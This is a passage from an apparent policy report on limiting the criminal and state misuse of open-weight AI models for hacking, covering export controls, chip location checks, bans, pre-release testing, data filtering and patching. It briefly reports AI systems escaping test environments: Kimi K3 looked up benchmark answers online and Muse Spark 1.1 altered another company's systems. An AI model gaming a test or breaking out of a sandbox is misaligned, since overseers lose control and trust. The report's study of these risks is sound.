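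Inference is also easier to divide than training. BIS adds together the chips in linked data centres that share a workload, which makes sense for training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Copies of a finished model don't have to communicate, so someone could run them in several unconnected places, each below the threshold. The rule is well designed for its stated purpose of slowing the training of new Chinese models, but it will do little to stop people from using K3.

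The rule can also apply after chips are delivered. If a data centre starts renting chips it already owns to a restricted company, and the total passes the threshold, the operator needs a licence, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, so it is too early to know how much rented computing the rule will cut off.

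The rule leaves a large gap because it covers only foreign data centres. Chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so this rule does not stop a restricted company from renting them there. The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access. BIS has now acted even though Congress has not passed the bill.

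### Customer checks

The November rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. A data centre must check whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, and the chip seller must obtain evidence of those checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This arrangement is clever because it gives Nvidia and its distributors a reason to question data centres that BIS has no staff to visit.

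A customer can get around ownership checks by using a company whose registered owner is a stand-in, or by buying through a reseller. The rule tries to address resellers and, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. Still, each extra intermediary makes it harder to find the real user. Governments could also look for unexplained computing capacity. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures could reveal missing chips, but not what a customer does with the remaining ones.

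Small rentals are harder to control. A ransomware gang needs one B300 server, which is about a thirtieth of the November threshold, and gangs are rarely registered companies with a headquarters. A general duty to verify customers' identities would be more relevant to them, but the Trump administration dropped that idea for American cloud companies. A criminal can get past even a strict identity check by using stolen papers or breaking into an honest customer's account, but that would at least require another crime and give investigators another trail to follow.

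A gang can also avoid renting chips by paying a company that already runs the model. UK AISI gives a figure of $1.19 for 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which almost anyone can afford. Since none of the five hosts RUSI examined described a compulsory safety filter, checks on hosted models may be the most useful checks for stopping small actors. A host sees the customer's name and requests, and can block the account. But checks would push some of the worst customers to hosts in other countries, or to smaller models on their own machines.

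### Location checks and remote locks

A chip could help to prove where it is. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers in t milliseconds can be no more than about

200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t kilometres

away. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, and Shenzhen is about 2,600. A server in Singapore could accept an answer from Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, whereas a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26. Real networks add delays that make an honest chip seem further away, but a smuggler can't make the signal go faster.

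Someone could evade a location check by extracting the chip's secret key and having another device answer from the approved place, though this is difficult if the manufacturer has protected the key well. The owner could also disconnect the chip and ignore the checks. The authorities would then know that something was wrong, but the chip would still work. The simplest evasion is to leave the chip in Malaysia and use it remotely from China. The location check would correctly place the chip in Malaysia but would not detect who was using it, so customer checks are also needed.

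A remote lock would make the check harder to ignore. The chip would need a new digital permit every few weeks and would slow down or stop without one. Its manufacturer or a government could refuse to renew the permit for a stolen chip. A thief would then have to defeat the lock on every chip, which is much harder than forging a shipping document.

Nvidia opposes such locks. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that they would give hackers and hostile governments a way to disable important computers. This objection is serious for a lock that can be triggered at any moment, since someone who stole a single signing key might be able to shut down hospitals and banks. It is weaker against location checks alone, because they can't turn anything off.

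US senators were still considering proposals for chip tracking in November 2026. A law would take years to have much effect, because chips already in use don't have these locks and will keep working.

### Chinese-made chips

American restrictions also encourage China to make its own chips. By December 2025, people in the industry increasingly saw Huawei's Ascend 910C as good enough for commercial use, though less powerful than Nvidia's best, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) reports that China's government had told new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese chips, and had ordered those less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones.

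A weaker chip is a bigger handicap in training than in inference. If a Chinese chip does half the work of an American one, a hacking group running a model can use twice as many chips or wait longer for answers. But a developer training a large model has to connect thousands of these chips and keep them all working for months.

The restrictions may therefore affect released models mainly before release, by delaying the next Chinese model or making it worse. Even that effect is in some doubt. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. If DePue is right, some of the leading developers of released models have found ways around the controls, and the November rule could affect them a good deal.

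### How falling costs weaken the controls

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and software. More people can afford a given level of ability (the access effect), and everyone gets more from the same budget (the performance effect), including the biggest spenders, who usually reach new abilities first. The paper argues that leading developers and governments should use the time before a dangerous ability spreads to prepare for it.

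Releasing a model's weights removes the cost of training for everyone else at once and leaves only the cost of inference, so there is less time to prepare. Falling inference costs then have the same two effects as falling training costs. A gang can eventually afford what only a government could afford before, while the government can afford to run many more agents.

Inference is getting cheaper very quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of some harmful project starts at $1 million and falls at that rate, after t years it will be

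$1,000,000 ÷ 13^t

That is about $77,000 after one year and about $6,000 after two. The table shows how long the cost would take to fall within various budgets, with a slower, invented rate for comparison.

| Budget | An actor with about this much | If costs fall 13-fold a year | If costs fall 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | A small criminal gang | 11 months | 25 months |
| $50,000 | The upper end of most terrorist plots in western Europe | 14 months | 33 months |
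| $10,000 | One competent hacker | 22 months | 50 months |
| $1,000 | A student | 32 months | 75 months |

Anyone who wants to run a model privately will probably have to wait longer than the faster column shows. Epoch AI's estimate concerns the cost of getting answers, and a hosted model can get cheaper without needing less hardware if the host accepts a smaller profit or fills its servers with requests from thousands of customers at once. A gang with a private server must pay for the whole machine even when it sits idle most of the day.

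K3 will still need 1.56 terabytes of memory in 2028, unless someone compresses it further and accepts worse answers. The hardware requirement falls when a newer, smaller model can do the same work. To fit on one H100, that model would have to be about a twentieth of K3's size. Chips may also become cheaper, but new restrictions or a shortage could raise prices.

Costs also fall at very different rates for different tasks. Epoch AI found that the cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, while Epoch's average rate would give a 47-fold drop over 18 months. Nobody has published a comparable series for hacking. The test in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found planted flaws for $0.81 each suggests that cost is already no obstacle to finding simple flaws. Writing difficult exploits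 still seems to need larger models.

### Who the controls hold back, and for how long

China's government can already run any released model. Chip controls limit how many agents it can run at once and how quickly Chinese companies can train better models. These limits could last for years, for as long as Chinese factories produce fewer and weaker chips, but smuggling and rented computing weaken them.

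North Korea and Iran have fewer chips and worse access to suppliers, so controls should restrict them more. They might struggle to run thousands of agents without help from China or rented servers abroad. Controls are less likely to stop them from getting a single K3 server, which costs about £250,000. The proceeds of the Binance theft would pay for that thousands of times over. Smuggling one machine would take some effort, but probably weeks or months rather than years.

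So far, price has mattered more to hackers than law. TeamT5 thought K3 was too expensive for the Chinese groups it follows, which used DeepSeek instead. Price also limits small criminal gangs. If smaller models keep improving, these gangs might have to wait one to three years before a model as good as K3 runs on hardware they can comfortably afford, though a successful gang could pay for a server to run K3 today.

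Terrorists and lone actors generally can't afford to run K3 privately, and judging by the table, someone with $1,000 could be waiting until 2029 or later. But they can already run smaller models on a single chip and use the largest ones through a host for a few dollars. Export licences and location checks on chips don't stop people from using a host, and only the host can refuse to serve them.

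## Restricting distribution and the release of more capable models

A government could order companies to stop hosting Kimi K3 for customers and order public model libraries such as Hugging Face to delete its files. These orders make a released model harder to get but can't eliminate it. Most proposals therefore focus on the next model, which its developer can still test, alter or keep private.

### Removing and banning released models

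Removal is the simplest measure. The developer or a government asks a site to delete a model's files, and the site can then catch exact copies by comparing new uploads with a digital fingerprint of the originals. Changing even a few weights changes the fingerprint, so the site would need another way to find altered versions, and Hugging Face has thousands of them.

A ban on commercial hosting would also stop companies from running the model for customers. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the Trump administration considered a milder version in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. A ban on use is the most sweeping option because it forbids companies to run the model even on their own computers. The Commerce Department considered something close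 to this, which would have used its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations to block unlicensed American access to Chinese models.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for banning any model that fails a safety assessment, but not open models in general. People mostly get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run models on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. A ban would push dangerous models into the underground markets that sell stolen credit cards, where ordinary people rarely go. MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

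In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese models. He wrote that it would do nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This argument is convincing against a ban on use but weaker against a ban on hosting, because a criminal can be a customer of a legitimate business that hosts the models.

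How much a ban helps depends largely on who would do the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people would misuse a model casually and 20 are determined to cause serious harm. A ban that stopped 90% of the casual misusers and 10% of the determined ones would cut the total from 1,020 to 118, but 18 of the 20 most dangerous people would still have the model. Such a ban could be good at reducing petty fraud and harassment but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

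Determined people can also avoid the big sites. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released its model Mixtral by posting a BitTorrent link on social media. BitTorrent doesn't need a central library. People who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so the file stays available as long as the people sharing it have every piece between them. Mistral wanted the publicity, but anyone can share a banned model in the same way.

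Mixtral took up roughly 90 gigabytes, and K3 is about 17 times bigger. Fewer people have the space to store K3 and keep sharing it, so removing it from the main sites might make it noticeably harder to find. Removal would make little difference to a foreign intelligence service, which could have copied K3 on the day it was released.

A hosting ban probably affects small actors more than removal does, at least for the largest models. Small actors can't afford the hardware to run these models themselves, so a ban would leave them only foreign hosts or ones that break the law. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies are the main difficulty and thinks the answer is cooperation with other governments, especially China's.

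Some officials want to ban Chinese models for reasons mostly unrelated to hackers or terrorists. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, worries that the models could spread propaganda or contain hidden flaws that someone could trigger later. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured a harsher approach and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a more permissive one. A ban on use might protect American businesses from such flaws, but it would be expensive. By the summer of 2026, Chinese models handled close to 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that thousands of developers use to reach AI models.

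### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026, four days after news that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, 25 companies published a letter against restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter never mentions China. Google and OpenAI signed it a little later, and by 3 August it had more than 270 signatories.

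Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. The signatories still oppose a ban, partly on security grounds. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks, and that open weights let many separate teams look for a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects many people at once.

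The best evidence for the first argument is still the attack on Hugging Face, whose staff turned to a model of Chinese origin because closed models refused to help. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, said the company needed a model it could run on its own infrastructure. Developers of closed models could partly fix this problem by giving trusted defenders versions with fewer filters, but a small company may not have that access when it is attacked, while anyone can download a released model.

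The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, which many people inspect and repair, but the comparison is only partly right. The owner of a web server wants its flaws repaired because they put the owner at risk, whereas people who would use a released model to write malware want to keep the version that helps them. Inspectors also learn far less from reading billions of weights than from reading a program's code.

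Most of the signatories have a commercial interest in released models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and many of the smaller companies host them or build products on them. But the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which see more attacks than almost anyone, also signed. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells only closed models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

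Anthropic and the signatories disagree less than the quarrel suggested. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control. He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology, where he thinks an attack could take much less time than preparing a defence. He wanted testing to settle such questions. The signatories wanted to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. If a release is irreversible, it could be too late to withhold the model once a harm has been demonstrated.

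### Testing before release

A developer or an outside laboratory can test a finished model for dangerous abilities before the developer releases the weights. If the tests find any, the developer can retrain the model, offer it only as a service, or delay its release until defences improve.

Users can remove a released model's safeguards, so a developer assessing the risks of release can test the model without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, on the assumption that someone else would try. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that even these versions did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level. In biology they were at most slightly better than existing released models. OpenAI took this as support for releasing gpt-oss. The method only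 measures what OpenAI's staff could achieve with the techniques of 2025, and someone may later do better with the same weights.

Moonshot opened K3 to users as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. UK AISI and CAISI reported their hacking results between those dates, but neither institute could order a Chinese company to wait. In August, when the weights were already public, K3 drew attention for having escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

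Testing can delay a model when the developer has agreed to act on the results. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its upcoming model Astra. The company slowed Astra's development until suitable safeguards were ready, as its safety policy required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Most major developers of released models had no such policy when Zhang reviewed them.

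Developers have options between full release and none. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American company Thinking Machines describes a similar policy of widening access in stages, each time choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too risky today might become safe to release once defenders have caught up. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might go only to verified users.

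Giving weights to verified users is risky because one leak is enough. If 100 organisations have the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had shared them over BitTorrent. If Meta had instead let the researchers use the model on its own computers, the weights would not have leaked this way, but the researchers could not have studied the model as thoroughly.

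### What the American framework requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, setting up the main American scheme for testing AI models before release. The order directs officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

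All of this is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing, publishing or distributing AI models. It does not mention open-weight or foreign models, so it requires nothing of a company like Moonshot.

Officials had finished the framework by the start of August, but Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Outsiders know about it only from people who attended meetings there. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that, at one of those meetings, officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

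Meta disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and the exclusion would exempt it from the tests that a closed version would face. MacCarthy objects that publishing a model's weights is no reason to exempt it. If anything, the tests matter more for a published model, because Meta could switch off a closed model that misbehaved but not the copies of a published one that other people run.

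Including released models would help mainly with American ones. A voluntary scheme relies on companies wanting the American government's approval, and one person familiar with the talks told Axios that "China doesn't care about that". MacCarthy would make passing the tests a condition of selling in the United States. This could influence some Chinese developers that sell there, such as Z.AI, which offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A developer that wanted to spread its model and didn't care about American revenue could ignore the condition.

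Amodei wants mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and accepts that it would have to be worldwide to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because those weapons would endanger China too.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the first American export controls on model weights. A company needed a licence to send weights to many foreign destinations if the model had been trained with at least 10^26 calculations. The rule exempted published weights, so a company that might have needed a licence to send a closed model to a data centre abroad could have published the same model without one.

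The exemption followed a general principle of American export law, which mostly does not restrict published information. It also meant the rule addressed theft and transfers of closed models and could never have contained a released one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes. The order that made Anthropic switch off two closed models in June 2026 was a separate measure, which the government later lifted, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

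China may now go further. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them to do with AI. The draft would ban the export of AI with strong offensive abilities, such as a high success rate at writing and running malicious code, evading defences or copying itself. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that exporters would also need a licence for the weights of any leading model that meets at least one of these tests:

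- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 calculations
- it has at least two trillion weights
- it ranks in the top ten on a Chinese or international leaderboard, for ability, usage or another measure

No Chinese model had reached 10^26 calculations by October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. K3 easily passes the size test of two trillion weights. DeepSeek's models, which hackers seem to prefer, are smaller than that, but V4.1 Flash might qualify because it was then the most-used model on OpenRouter.

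The licences might not restrict much. Developers who publish their models openly would get a licence automatically. A ministry spokesperson suggested that these developers could report a release and go ahead at once, although automatic licences for physical goods usually take ten working days. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. Colville thinks that the government's priority is to monitor releases and that the same system would let it delay or block them later.

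The ban on offensive AI could have more effect, depending on how officials treat a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking. The ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems by "non-state actors or malicious entities". But an export ban applies only to foreigners, so it would not restrict Vapor Panda or the other Chinese groups behind many of the best-documented attacks with released models.

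Some Chinese developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release. Companies may have had motives other than the draft controls. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only a week after the ministries published their proposal, so it must have started removing much of the hacking material from the model's training before then.

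### Training models without dangerous material

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where someone can recover it. A developer can instead try to keep the knowledge out by removing certain documents from the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, trained models from scratch on the rest, and compared them with models trained on everything. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did about as well on unrelated tasks. They also withstood far more hostile retraining than models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question. Filtering therefore works better against people who don't know what to look for than against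 the microbiology student in Zhang's example.

Moonshot tried something similar for hacking. K3.1 Pro kept getting better at exploiting security flaws as training continued, although Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking tool. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in its general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

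Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had trained on the hacking material. Each model had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software such as Linux, with the usual protections switched on. Each received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. The table combines results from Maier, Constantin and *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

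| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the hacking material | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but offset only a small part of its improvement over K3. Without filtering, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

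Other results also suggest that K3.1 Pro is good at hacking. It scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, more than double K3's score in July and close to the leading American models' average at that time. The set-ups may have differed, but that probably can't explain such a large improvement over K3. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest hacking score of any released model and found that it refused none of the questions on safety grounds.

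Filtering seems to suit biology better than hacking. A model can be excellent at programming without knowing how to grow a virus, but it is much harder to make one that can repair software flaws but not exploit them. Moonshot also wanted K3.1 Pro to help defenders check old code, which uses many of the same skills as exploiting flaws.

Someone with the weights and enough computing power can also train a filtered model further and restore some of what filtering removed. The 90.5% score gives a rough idea of how much a skilled team might regain in K3.1 Pro's case. Few criminals could manage that training, and they would gain little from it, since the released version already solves four tasks in five. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, seems about right in calling filtering "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but "not perfect".

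Moonshot justified the release by saying that the model was less capable than the best closed ones. The Indian Express quotes the company's aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak limit, because the frontier keeps moving and the developers of the strongest closed models restrict who can use them. A released model can be slightly worse than Mythos 5 and still be the best hacking tool a criminal can get.

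Withholding K3.1 Pro would not have kept its abilities from everyone. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training added, and K3's weights were already public. A government with plenty of chips and good engineers could attempt the same improvement. Restrictions on new releases are most effective at slowing actors who can run a model but lack the resources to improve one.

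### Acting against distillation

Chinese developers have allegedly saved work by training their models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. Amodei thinks this lets Chinese companies get much more out of their limited supply of chips and stay within a few months of the leading American models. If he is right, preventing distillation would delay the next released models without restricting the publication of weights.

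In September 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' reasoning. It first saw a little suspicious activity on 1 July, then 16,000 requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI shut the campaign down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of the campaign, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company published no evidence. Moonshot's K3 was already available by 16 July, so the campaign can have contributed little to it, but it could have contributed to K3.1 Pro.

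Companies can make distillation harder by checking new accounts, looking for unusual request patterns and sharing what they find. OpenAI did all three. In July, Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List restrictions for what he called industrial-scale theft. Sanctions would be easier to defend if the government published its evidence, because ordinary users also send large numbers of requests.

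The signatories of the July letter accept targeted legal measures against unlawful extraction but want to protect ordinary distillation, which companies use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. This distinction can be hard to apply because a developer abroad can buy thousands of accounts through intermediaries and look like thousands of separate customers.

A crackdown would probably lengthen the capability lag, but nobody has shown by how much. It would also limit hacking skill less than general ability, because a developer can apparently give a model much of that skill by training it to program well, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

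## Strengthening computer systems before attackers act

Restrictions on models work only if a developer, a hosting company or a government cooperates, but defenders can repair a security flaw without the attacker's cooperation and without knowing who the attacker is. Once the owner of a server installs the repair, called a patch, nobody can get in through that flaw, whether they run GLM-5.3 on their own hardware or work for a government that has never signed an agreement.

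Patching is deterrence by denial because it lowers the attacker's chance of success (q in the deterrence condition). A small example comes from Pwn2Own, a hacking contest held in Berlin in 2026 that pays competitors who break into up-to-date software. Six entries had registered to attack the Firefox browser. Two days before the contest, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, patched a flaw that OpenAI had found while testing GPT-5.5. Five of the six entries withdrew, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), and nobody broke into Firefox. Real attackers have more options than those contestants did, and a single patch may only lead them to attack the mail server or use a stolen password instead.

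### From discovery to installation: a flaw in PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 it needed emergency patches for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell.

When PHP runs out of memory, it abandons its current task and jumps to a clean-up routine. If it was halfway through building a piece of data, the routine treats the unfinished piece as complete. An attacker who sends the right web request can exploit this to run any program on the server. PHP's maintainers had known about the weakness since 2024 but did not think it urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). They have one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and they struggled to find a fix that wouldn't break other people's software.

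In early August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, working partly with OpenAI's models, turned an old weakness in PHP into a working attack. OpenAI and the Google-owned company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a Wiz researcher said nobody had fixed the bug because an attacker couldn't use it, "at least, not a human one". The PHP project released its patch on 21 October, more than two months after Calif had a working exploit.

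Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the 45 minutes after the announcement and millions by the next day. It had also seen thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, so word had probably leaked. Cloudflare had turned on filters about nine hours beforehand, which gave some protection to customers who hadn't yet installed the patch. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution.

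Installing the patches was the slowest stage. The first official patches covered only PHP 8.2 and newer, although 27% of PHP sites ran version 7 and 7.7% ran version 5, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*. Patches for versions 7.4 to 8.1 began to appear the same day, and other companies adapted them for older versions. Some owners can't simply upgrade, because moving from PHP 7 to PHP 8 may mean revising the website's own code. Many storage and network devices also have PHP built in, and their owners have to wait for the manufacturer to provide an update.

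The security company Censys first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable installations. The number then fell by roughly a million a day, to about 29 million. Patching the rest will probably take much longer than the month this pace implies, because the most careful owners tend to patch first. The count is rough because many owners have hidden their version numbers.

The known damage is small compared with the number of attempts. Tom's Hardware describes one campaign that combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take full control of 25 servers, apparently linked to the US government. An attacker has to know exactly which build of PHP a server runs, which probably protected many people.

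### How AI speeds up both sides

In mid-October OpenAI used an automated system to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. In ten days the system found 2,300 possible flaws and wrote 948 working exploits, each of which gives full control to someone who already has ordinary access to the machine. The exploits cost about $1,279 each, while the hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for one, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). OpenAI used an unreleased model and is reporting the flaws to Linux's developers. If released models continue to lag behind unreleased ones by the usual amount of time, a criminal gang might be able to do something similar within a year.

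Patches can help attackers too, because comparing the old code with the new reveals what was wrong. Google has seen hackers use AI to do this. The risk is greatest when a patch reaches users in stages. Linux's developers fixed a serious networking flaw in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which supply Linux to many organisations, were still preparing their own fixes. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature, and saw what looked like people searching for them. A two-week delay was once reasonable, but it is harder to justify now that a model can write the exploit, as Claude did for this flaw.

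Defenders gain most when they own the code and can change it themselves. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. OpenAI found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 component, and Google fixed three of them within days of their appearing in the code, before most attackers would have had time to use them.

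Organisations that run old software depend on others to fix its flaws. IBM and Red Hat run a programme that adapts patches to the older versions companies still use, and they say it has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. But Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the companies did not name the libraries or say how serious the flaws were. Anyone outside the programme has to wait for a public fix, which may require a newer version than the one they run.

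### Glasswing, Patch the Planet and the Five Eyes call

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders access to its Mythos Preview model, which was not available to the public. About 50 organisations took part at first, including many that make widely used software. In the first weeks, they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

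Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic expected many more patches within its usual 90-day disclosure period, but by November the backlog had grown.

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet on 22 June with the security company Trail of Bits to relieve maintainers of this work. Engineers check every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it, then write and test a patch. The table compares the November counts from Anthropic (2026) with the undated running totals in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*.

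| | Anthropic's open-source work | Patch the Planet |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 680 | 72 |
| Flaws reported | 5,087 | 2,055 |
| Flaws patched | 629 (12%) | 472 (23%) |

Patch the Planet's higher fix rate suggests that it helps to send a patch with a flaw report. The comparison is loose, because the two programmes chose different projects and may count differently. Even at the higher rate, three-quarters of the flaws remain open. Patch the Planet also found PHP2Shell, and its careful process still took from August to October.

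Critics think Glasswing has achieved less than Anthropic's numbers suggest. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details, and he called the data "fishy" (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. A newer Anthropic scanning service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from that service because they judged that the reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

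Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that patches arrived in time, or that other attacks went unnoticed.

Anthropic's ledger listed more than 1,600 duplicates by November, up from two in September. Garrity warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find it first. Three teams found PHP2Shell within about two months of each other, which supports that warning. If people searching with AI tend to find the same flaws, each patch is more likely to close a hole that attackers would have used, but delay is also more dangerous because attackers are more likely to find the hole first.

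In June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to act. They told company leaders that AI would transform hacking within months and listed five jobs:

- disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable
- install patches faster
- deal with software that no longer gets updates
- tighten control over who can log in
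- rehearse for a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen

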